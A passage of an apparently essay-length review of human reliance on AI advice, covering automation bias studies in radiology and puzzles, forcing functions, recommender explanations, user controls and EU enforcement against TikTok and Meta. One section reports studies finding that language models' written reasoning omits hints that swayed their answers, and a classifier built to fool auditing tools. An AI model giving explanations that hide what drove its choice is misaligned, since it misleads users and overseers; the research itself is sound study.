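In that experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

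| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could all see the scans, so they had evidence against any wrong suggestion. The most experienced used that evidence more often than the beginners did, but they still got fewer than half of the scans right when the suggestion was wrong.

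These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying them directly to practice, because the system was simulated. Ten correct suggestions in a row are a reason to trust a source, so a radiologist who relied on the system for the eleventh scan wasn't foolish. By the fiftieth, though, she had had 12 chances to notice that it made mistakes.

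The missing baseline matters in other studies too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with doctors in training, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the doctor would have made the same mistake alone.

A 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared how nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false alarms unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked without AI, but in only 7 when they saw the false alarm. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected this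 last group completely, but with only nine readers in the study, one unusually careful person could change the result.

An AI system can also miss a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report, describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI gave a false all-clear. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so some of them probably never took in the evidence that should have made them doubt the AI, rather than weighing it and siding with the AI anyway.

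### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They tested for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

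In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles in a university laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the others could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale in both cases. People with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

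People who worked alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71 per cent when it had the correct answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one. They were also more confident (77 out of 100, compared with 65), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors.

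The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting answer without any help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure.

It was not unreasonable to consult the chatbot, either. Suppose it had been right on a share *a* of the puzzles and people had responded to it in the same way. The percentage they solved would have been:

31.5 + 39.5 × a

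This is higher than 45.8 whenever the chatbot is right more than 36 per cent of the time, so even a poor chatbot would have helped the average participant. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best policy when a system is statistically better than its user.

The participants' confidence is harder to defend. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave asked participants to rate their confidence after each puzzle, and the ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. It may be reasonable to follow a source that is usually right, but people should be less sure of answers they haven't checked than of ones they have.

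Haste doesn't seem to explain why people followed wrong answers. In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72 per cent) as without it (75 per cent). In both experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

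### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, of rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both errors. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less willing to rely on it. Many preferred a human forecaster whose errors were larger.

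The same people can both follow wrong answers and reject correct ones. Suppose that a chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time and people respond to it as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Out of every 100 answers they ask for, they would follow about 8 of the 10 wrong ones and reject about 7 of the 90 correct ones. Since they would reject only about 2 wrong answers, most of their rejections would be mistakes. Whether they seem too trusting or too sceptical therefore depends on whether one looks at the wrong answers they followed or the answers they rejected.

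People need to be able to tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, and this seems to depend partly on feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people solved puzzles online. About half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92 per cent against 88).

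Seeing errors therefore made these people more selective, while it put Dietvorst's participants off the algorithm altogether. One possible reason is that a person can check the answer to a puzzle but not a forecast. After a bad answer to a puzzle, she can work through the next one herself, whereas after a bad forecast she can only trust the forecaster less in general. This would also explain why the experienced radiologists, who were better able to judge each scan, resisted wrong suggestions better than the beginners did.

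If this is right, the viewer is more like the people judging forecasts. She can't tell before watching which of the service's picks will disappoint her. After three bad films, she may give up on a service that still chooses better than she does, or she may blame bad luck when the service has got worse.

### Autoplay and phone habits

Netflix viewers can turn autoplay off in their settings, and *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) examines the effects of doing so. The researchers recruited 76 regular users in the United States who had always had autoplay on. Half of them turned it off for 10 to 17 days, and the researchers compared everyone's viewing records with those from the previous six months.

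People without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day than the group that kept it, and their sessions were almost 18 minutes shorter. These are large differences, since participants had previously watched about 50 minutes a day. The average gap between episodes grew by only 24 seconds. Having reached for the remote three times made one participant realise that she was on her third episode.

Before the experiment, 95 per cent of participants agreed they were in control of how long they spent on Netflix, but fewer than one in five kept track of how many episodes they watched. Fewer than half said they liked videos to play automatically, although all of them had autoplay on. Their sense of control evidently didn't depend on knowing how much a default setting affected them.

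Still, people may not have minded the influence. About half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it on again, mostly because it was convenient, while a third planned to leave it off. Their preferences deserve some weight because they had tried both settings, though none of them had seen the results.

Both groups watched more than usual during the experiment, perhaps because it made them think about Netflix, so the 21 minutes reflect a smaller increase rather than a fall. The records don't show whether anyone was watching. Several participants used Netflix to fall asleep, so some of the difference may come from episodes that played while the viewer slept. Series made up 86 per cent of viewing time, so autoplay mostly continued something the viewer had chosen. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the habit of continuing to watch than about trust in a recommender's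 picks.

Evidence on phones suggests that people notice such habits but underestimate them. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) temporarily paid people to use social media less. The effect outlasted the payments, which suggests that the use had been partly habitual. Participants also used their phones less when they could set limits. The study found signs that people give little thought to how their use now increases their use later, and are only partly aware of their problems with self-control. The authors estimate that these problems account for 31 per cent of social media use, though this figure depends on their model's assumptions as well as on the data.

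People are at least partly aware of the problem. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that social media and smartphones rank among the activities over which people most often feel they lack self-control. The many participants who set limits knew enough to want help. But someone who underestimates a habit may set a limit too high or too late.

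### Losing the skill to check

A doctor who always works with a system may also lose the ability to catch its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find adenomas. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

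The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of these patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, according to the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. The patients' age and sex do not explain the drop, since the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27 per cent in the raw figures and by 31 per cent after adjustment for both.

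Something else could have changed at the same time. Budzyń and colleagues stress that their study was observational, according to the press release on Scimex, a science news service. It had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. The four centres also performed more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, so tired or hurried doctors might account for part of the drop.

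Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have come to expect a machine to point out growths and begun to look less carefully, as the radiologists did when the AI found nothing abnormal. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but just as dangerous when the system is down.

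Scimex also mentions numerous trials in which AI helped doctors find more adenomas while they were using it. One expert told the Science Media Centre that some people might therefore not care about lost skills. Others might reply that a biased system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

The earlier example with independent errors shows how poorer skills could weaken supervision. The doctor and her system disagreed in 340 of 1,000 cases, including 70 of the system's 100 errors. If her accuracy falls from 70 to 60 per cent, they disagree in 420 cases, including only 60 of the errors. She is then right in 14 per cent of disagreements, down from 21 per cent. Because she raises more false alarms and catches fewer mistakes, the hospital has more reason to ignore her, and she gets even less practice. Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors worked without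 AI, not how well they spotted its errors, so the effect on supervision is an inference.

### Making people stop and think

People may catch more wrong advice if they have to do something, or wait, before seeing it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs of this kind, which they call cognitive forcing functions. One version of their tool showed its suggestion only if users asked for it, since unsolicited advice can provoke resistance. Another made users answer first and then let them revise. The third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

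The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three out of four meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to go through one of the forcing steps. The three steps worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

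| | No AI | AI suggestion at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the ingredient that the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

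The forcing steps reduced reliance on wrong suggestions by a quarter, but people given those suggestions still did worse on the same meals than people without AI. People found the tools with forcing steps more complex than those without. The small difference in how much they wanted to use the two kinds of tool could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the tool more did worse when it was wrong.

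Across all the meals, the forcing steps hardly changed accuracy. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that they picked the right ingredient for about 67 per cent of those meals, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw the suggestion at once. Making people think seems to have reduced automation bias but added some algorithm aversion.

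Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If these rates stayed the same and the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy would be about 66 per cent without the forcing steps and 63 per cent with them. If the AI was right only 60 per cent of the time, the figures would be 46 and 51 per cent. The two designs would be equally accurate if the AI was right about 80 per cent of the time. This rough calculation uses rounded averages, but it suggests that forcing steps are better suited to unreliable systems, or to cases where a good system is known to perform poorly, than to every recommendation a good system makes.

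The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work improved from 2 to 11 per cent on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Others improved from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. Most people don't seek out such work. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's suggestions is harder when you think* describes Louise David and colleagues' analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

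Later research has looked for gentler remedies. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on generative AI and reported that people rely less on wrong answers when the system expresses uncertainty in the first person or criticises its own output. Unlike the forcing steps, Shaw and Nave's combination of payment and feedback helped people whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Accuracy rose from 31 to 46 per cent on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, and from 69 to 81 per cent where it was right.

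But people in that group also did much better on a puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot, so they may have tried harder. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Outside a laboratory, giving feedback on every answer also requires already knowing the correct answers, in which case the chatbot would not be needed.

### Choices without an answer key

Researchers are cautious about applying these results even to similar tasks. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, notes that its evidence on automation bias comes from mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology. No comparable experiment has tested wrong suggestions during live ultrasound scanning. If a result from one kind of medical image may not hold for another, we can infer very little from these percentages about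 film recommendations.

In the experiments, a suggestion counted as wrong if it didn't match an answer the researchers already had. A viewer who watches the top recommended film without looking further and enjoys it has not made the radiologists' mistake, even if she would have enjoyed the tenth film more.

The finding about attention is more likely to carry over to recommenders. A viewer who expects the best film to be at the top has little reason to look at the rest, much as the radiologists looked less where the AI had marked nothing. But she will rarely find out what she missed, whereas a hospital may eventually learn about a missed cancer.

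She gets quick feedback on the films she watches, so the puzzle experiments give some reason to expect her to respond to a run of bad films. They give no reason to expect the saver, who gets no such feedback, to notice a bad fund.

Many purchases fall between puzzles and films because only part of the choice can be checked. A shopper can find out whether another shop sells the same coffee for less, though not whether he would have preferred tea. The saver can compare fees in the same way. Friction may work best on the parts that can be checked. Jessica (2022) notes in a blog post, *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, that asking people to think about whether a headline is accurate seems to make them less likely to spread misinformation. That question gives readers something to check. Asking the saver whether a fund is the cheapest of its kind does the same, but asking the viewer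 whether a film is the right one would only delay him.

A film service could test whether its viewers notice a decline. With their consent, it could choose half of them at random and put films it ranked fiftieth at the top of their screens for a month. If those viewers began to search more or abandon more films than the others, they would have noticed the decline well enough to act on it, even if they couldn't say what had changed. If they carried on as before, the result would be ambiguous, because they might be following the list out of habit, or the fiftieth film might suit them about as well as the first.

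## Whether explanations and user controls make deference more rational

A caption explaining why each film was recommended might help the viewer notice that her recommendations had got worse, and a button for rejecting a kind of film might let her correct them. Companies offer both, but these help only if the caption is true and informative and the button changes what she is recommended. European law now requires many platforms to describe how their recommenders work, and the largest ones to offer a feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user.

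### Persuading, informing and revealing

An explanation can persuade a person to take an option, help her judge whether it suits her, or reveal what produced the recommendation. "Everyone is talking about this film" may only persuade her. A synopsis helps her judge the film, even if the ranking model never used it. A printout of the model's weights would reveal what produced the recommendation, but she could not use it.

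In 2005, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney tested whether explanations inform people or merely persuade them. Participants rated a recommended book after seeing only an explanation of the recommendation, then rated it again after looking at the book itself. An informative explanation should lead to about the same rating both times. When people saw a chart of how similar readers had rated the book, they expected to like it more than they did. The two ratings were closer when the explanation showed words from the book's description, or books the participant had already rated that influenced the recommendation. In 2000, Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues had found that charts of this kind were especially good at persuading people to see a film.

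These results support Bartmann's view that "Others who watched X also liked Y" is an even less useful caption than "Because you watched X".

However, for a factor model like the one in the worked example, the explanation "Because you watched X" can be more accurate than any list of features. Suppose the service computes the viewer's vector by adding the vectors of the three films she has finished. Each finished film then contributes a fixed amount to film B's score, and rotating the axes doesn't change that amount.

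| Film she finished | Adds to B's score | Adds to A's score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Z | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Total | 1.16 | 0.88 |

If she had not watched X, A would have outscored B by 0.78 to 0.70, so B was recommended because she watched X. If she had not watched Y, B would still have outscored A, by 0.76 to 0.46. The explanation "Because you watched Y" would therefore cite a film that raised B's score but did not change the recommendation.

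The service can therefore identify the film that determined the recommendation, even if no nameable feature did. Bartmann would still object that the viewer doesn't learn what B and X have in common. But the viewer can act on what she does learn. If she watched X only to please her nephew, she can delete it from her history. She can't tell from the caption, though, whether the service made this comparison or just chose a title she would recognise.

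### Explanations made after the fact

Engineers often explain an opaque model by experimenting on it. LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, makes many altered copies of a case and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum of features that roughly matches the model's outputs for cases close to the original, and presents the features with the largest weights as the explanation. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published a year later, adds the features of a case one at a time, in every possible order or a sample of orders, and credits each feature with the average change it makes in the model's output.

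Even on a simple model, such methods can give different answers. Suppose the system in the treatment case adds 10 points to therapy A's estimated benefit if either of two blood tests is high, and the patient's results are high on both. If the doctor deletes either result alone from a copy of the record, the estimate stays the same, so she might conclude that neither counted. SHAP would credit each test with 5 points, because it averages over the two orders in which the tests can be added, and a test adds 10 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Neither answer shows her that one high result is enough to add the full 10 points.

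The deletion test for her patient's bad reaction has a similar limitation. The system may have used the reaction even if deleting it doesn't change the estimate, because another entry in the record, such as a note that the patient stopped taking the drug, may provide the same information.

A company could also design a model to mislead anyone who tries to explain it. The altered copies that LIME makes often don't resemble any real record. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that decided real cases by race but switched to a harmless feature when it detected an artificial case, so LIME usually named the harmless feature. The owner of the saver's app could hide the role of commissions in the same way, although a regulator with records of real recommendations would have a good chance of finding out.

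Engineers can still learn a lot from these methods. If an explanation gives a large weight to the type of scanner a hospital uses, they should check whether the system's predictions depend on it. A patient or saver who receives the same explanation can't run that check, so he learns much less from it.

### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, people judged whether reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. They received advice, with or without an explanation, from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

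Later studies mostly had similar results. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations from a language model increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when they came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

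Explanations helped in some experiments that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023. Participants had to find the way out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion much easier to check, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. They also followed fewer when the explanation was easier to read or the reward for a correct answer was larger. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

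Suppose a correct exit pays 50 pence and the system is wrong one time in five. Checking its suggestion and correcting any error gains 10 pence on average. Someone who would pay 15 pence to avoid the effort of checking should follow the system without checking. If an explanation makes checking easy enough that she would pay only 5 pence to avoid it, she should check.

An explanation can therefore help even if it isn't faithful, provided it points to something a person can verify. The saver can check in a minute whether a fund charges 0.2 per cent a year, but not whether it "fits your long-term goals", which may reassure him just as much. Sources probably helped Kim's participants by giving them somewhere to check.

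Even an explanation with no content may reassure people. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a prototype that recommended meals. Some participants received real explanations, others received empty ones that conveyed no information about the choice, and the rest received none. Participants given empty explanations reported about as much trust as those given real ones. With only 30 participants, the study is weak evidence that the two kinds produce equal trust. It is still a reason not to judge explanations by how much users trust the system afterwards, even though trust is often the easiest thing to measure.

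### Asking "why this one?"

Someone who talks to a recommender can ask for more than a one-line explanation. For example, a saver can ask why the assistant recommended a particular fund, what would have led it to recommend a different one, and whether a cheaper one exists. Even if the answers contain facts he can check, they may misstate why the assistant picked the fund.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured how often this happens when language models answer multiple-choice questions. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

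Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't be basing both answers on the rivers' lengths. Their 2025 paper reports rates of such behaviour from 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

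Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on one measure and badly on the other. A model's explanations can be consistent and still omit an influence that would be awkward to disclose. The planted hint is the closer comparison for the saver, because a payment from a fund company could affect the pick in much the same way. But the models in both papers are old, and neither study tested recommendations, so we can't apply these percentages to today's shopping or investment assistants.

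In some products, a separate ranking model may pick the fund, and a language model then writes a paragraph about it. If the language model has no information about the ranking, its explanation can only be a guess. Engineers could let the language model rerun the ranking with one thing changed. It could then report, for example, that fund B would have come first if no fund had paid commission. A regulator could repeat that test, but nobody would learn much by having the model write its paragraph again.

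### Buttons that work and buttons that don't

A user also needs less explanation if she can change the result. A viewer who doesn't know why she is being shown so many horror films can press "not interested" and see whether they go away. If they do, she has learned something about the system and gets better recommendations.

User controls often have little effect on recommendations. In 2022, Mozilla tested YouTube's controls with more than 20,000 volunteers, comparing them with users whose rejections it didn't send to YouTube. Pressing "not interested" prevented only 11 per cent of recommendations similar to the rejected video. "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective control, preventing 43 per cent.

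The European Commission has a similar complaint about TikTok. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, it has provisionally found that the app's algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch a video than to their requests to see fewer like it. A user who watches a weight-loss video for a long time and then asks to see fewer may therefore get more of them. TikTok users can also reset the feed, which erases the record of what they watched but doesn't change the weight given to watch time. Clubic's *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* notes that the app starts learning from their viewing again after a reset.

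Like empty explanations, controls can reassure people even when they don't work. In 2018, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a social media feed with settings that either worked or had random effects. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked, and often blamed themselves when the results weren't what they expected. Knowing about algorithms may not protect people either. *Recommender Systems and Autonomy*, by Djeffal, Hitrova and Magrani, cites research in which people who were aware of algorithms remained confident of their own autonomy and didn't allow for how algorithms might influence them.

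Settings for topics and aims go further than a reject button, because the user decides in advance what the system should look for. Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, interviewed 30 American students about such a choice. They asked what Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world, should tell lenders if it began to promote borrowers whom its recommender had neglected. Most students wanted to know about the aim, and several wanted to choose between the fairer ranking and a purely personal one. One called the promotion "manipulative in some sort of way" and suggested a short notice of the change with the whole list below it. Very few had thought before about how recommendations affect the people being recommended.

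The sample is small, and what people request in an interview may differ from what they use. But Kiva could meet the students' modest request with two sentences of text and a switch, without explaining how any model works. The saver's app could similarly let him exclude funds that pay commission.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act became law in 2022. Article 27 requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, in plain language, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the app where the ranking appears. Small companies are exempt. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU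 to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person, such as her interests.

Neither article requires a platform to explain an individual recommendation, so TikTok could satisfy much of Article 27 by stating that it gives viewing time heavy weight and explaining why. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores and publishes what its users provide. A film service that streams its own licensed catalogue falls outside this definition, as would the saver's app and the doctor's system.

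Before drafting the Act, the Commission asked the public whether they could find out enough about why platforms recommended things to them. Ruohonen (2023), in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, sorted the written replies and counted 583 respondents who said they could not and 58 who said they could at least partly, so 91 per cent of those who gave a clear answer were dissatisfied. This isn't an estimate of public opinion, because people who answer consultations are more likely to have a grievance, and the 2,863 valid responses to the whole consultation included some from companies and lobby groups.

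The complaints themselves are more useful. Respondents who had looked for information found it too vague, too hard to understand or misleading. Some wanted to know who was behind a recommendation, and others wanted to know how to block recommendations altogether. These respondents mostly needed to know the system's purpose and be able to opt out, rather than to have the model's workings explained. Ruohonen concludes that the Act adopted only a few of the respondents' many proposals. Its Article 26 does require platforms to say who paid for an advertisement.

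Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in Amsterdam in 2025 over users' ability to opt out of profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Users could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps switched them back when they visited another section or closed and reopened the app, according to Security.NL's *Meta verliest hoger beroep in zaak over profilerende tijdlijn Facebook en Instagram*. In October 2025 the court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to preserve the user's choice. The judge considered the old design a "dark pattern", meaning one that pushes users away from what they chose, according to El Especialito's *Meta acepta cronologías sin algoritmos en Países Bajos*.

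Meta appealed, though Bits of Freedom said in January 2026 that Meta was disputing little more than urgency and deadlines. On 10 March the appeals court upheld the order, found that Meta had made many but not all of the changes, and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The ruling covers only users in the Netherlands. Meta said that it was confident it complied with the Act and that it would contest the matter in full proceedings, according to CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*.

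Even specialists needed months to check whether Meta had obeyed the orders. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026) describes the group's repeated tests of the apps while Meta introduced the changes in stages and showed different designs to different people. Two months after many users had received the new version, at least 4 per cent still had the old one. Bits of Freedom now thinks that Meta complies with all the orders, but Meta has taken the case to the highest court. An ordinary user who noticed her feed changing back could not have told whether the cause was a fault, a trial or a policy.

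The Commission has concentrated on design. In February 2026 it objected to TikTok's autoplay, endless scrolling, notifications and highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the Commission made similar findings against Meta in July, including that users can easily dismiss Instagram's reminders to take a break. It also cites American researchers who found that 66 per cent of Instagram's safety tools for young people either didn't work or were too hard to find. Meta replied that the reminders work as intended and leave the decision to the user.

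On 6 November the Commission turned to what TikTok's algorithm selects. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that the Commission suggested TikTok rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called several of the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control, according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*. All these findings are provisional. The first fine under the Act went to X in December 2025 and concerned other duties. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* puts it at £104 million.

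User control may also affect who is liable for harmful posts. Hof (2026) reports in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* that the EU's Court of Justice ruled this year on when companies are liable for content their algorithms spread. A German court has since named Mastodon and Bluesky as examples of networks that could keep the legal protection for hosts. Hof thinks the court got Bluesky's feeds wrong but that its reasoning about user control may be useful.

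### Why so few people switch

An unnamed official told Politico that only 0.2 per cent of TikTok users choose the feed without personalisation, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). The Hungarian newspaper takes this to mean that practically nobody wants such a feed. But the other 99.8 per cent include people who never found the option or never thought about it, as well as people who tried it and disliked it, and it would take a trial to separate them.

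A feed without profiling is easier to understand, but it isn't necessarily better to read, and most people may well prefer personalisation. In the Twitter audit, readers slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall and disliked only its political picks. In Guess and colleagues' experiment on Facebook and Instagram, people given a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

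Article 38 gives users a choice between feeds with and without profiling, but they may want a different choice. A viewer might prefer a feed that learns her taste from what she asks for and ignores how long she watches. That feed would still use profiling, so Article 38 doesn't require anyone to build it. The changes the Commission wants from TikTok would bring its feed closer to this, and they would also affect people who never open the settings.

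The number of steps also matters. In a separate case, Meta promised to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of the previous 11 to 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. A company could learn how much of the low uptake was due to the design by measuring how many people use a control before and after such a change.

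### Questions in place of steering

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) thinks people face too many decisions to manage without help, but that steering them towards outcomes chosen for them makes their judgements less their own. He proposes AI systems that work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has faced the main questions and leaves the conclusion to her. He argues that a view reached this way is the student's own, even if the tutor supplied every question.

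Koralus tests a judgement by asking whether it would survive the relevant questions if the person considered them. In his example, he is ordering food through an app in a hurry. He would pick fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and would probably pick the same after long reflection. If the app displays a large sign about today's most popular dish, he may order that for fear of missing out, a motive he would reject on reflection. The sign is accurate and removes no options, but it moves him away from a choice he could defend.

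People don't have to ask themselves the questions every time. Someone who has stocked his fridge with care can eat what he finds there, because the choice would hold up if he thought about it. Koralus adds that a person having a lovely dinner with friends need not consider whether the people at another table are lovelier. Deliberate deference fits this pattern well, since a viewer who has carefully chosen a film service can watch what it recommends and only has to respond when a real question comes up.

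But choosing the questions is also a way of steering the user. Suppose that whenever the saver looks at fund B, his assistant asks whether he has considered its risks, but it never asks about the fees of fund A, which pays commission. Each question is fair, yet the selection pushes him towards A. Koralus recognises that questions can manipulate, so he requires that the system itself seek the truth, that users own and control it, that it keep their deliberations private and that they can choose among competing systems. But if the assistant is opaque, the saver can't see what it aims at, so he still has to judge it by its record or its owner's incentives.

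Koralus proposes a design but doesn't test it. He cites a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues as an early sign that the goal is realistic. In that study, conversations with a chatbot lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But the researchers had told the chatbot to persuade people. The study therefore shows that an AI system can change minds with arguments and evidence, but leaves open whether one that only raises questions would do as well. People may also tire of an assistant that acts as a tutor. Forcing steps made a tool seem more complex in the earlier experiments, and an assistant that questioned every routine choice, such as an order of fish, would soon lose users.

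### Which remedy answers which worry

The three views ask for different things, so a remedy that satisfies one may do nothing for another.

| Remedy | If the worry is an unintelligible choice | If the worry is reliability | If the worry is habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true "because you watched X" | Helps a little, as it leaves out the features | Gives no error rate | Easy to ignore |
| A faithful list of features | Meets Bartmann's demand if the user shares the standard | Helps testers find faults | Helps if she can check it quickly |
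| An assistant's fluent answer | Helps only if it is faithful | Adds nothing unless someone tests it | May make her less watchful |
| Settings for topics and aims | Lets her supply part of the standard | Can make the system pursue what she wants | Makes her decide at least once |
| A feed without profiling | Satisfies it if the rule is simple, such as newest first | May serve her worse | She can scroll just as mindlessly |
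| Well-chosen questions | Help her find reasons of her own | Need testing like any advice | Answer it until she clicks through them |

Settings that let users specify their aims do best across the table, and they don't depend on anyone being able to understand how the model works. They are also easy to fake, so somebody has to test whether they change the output. Bartmann accepts them in the recipe case, but for films he would still want to know which features the filter used.

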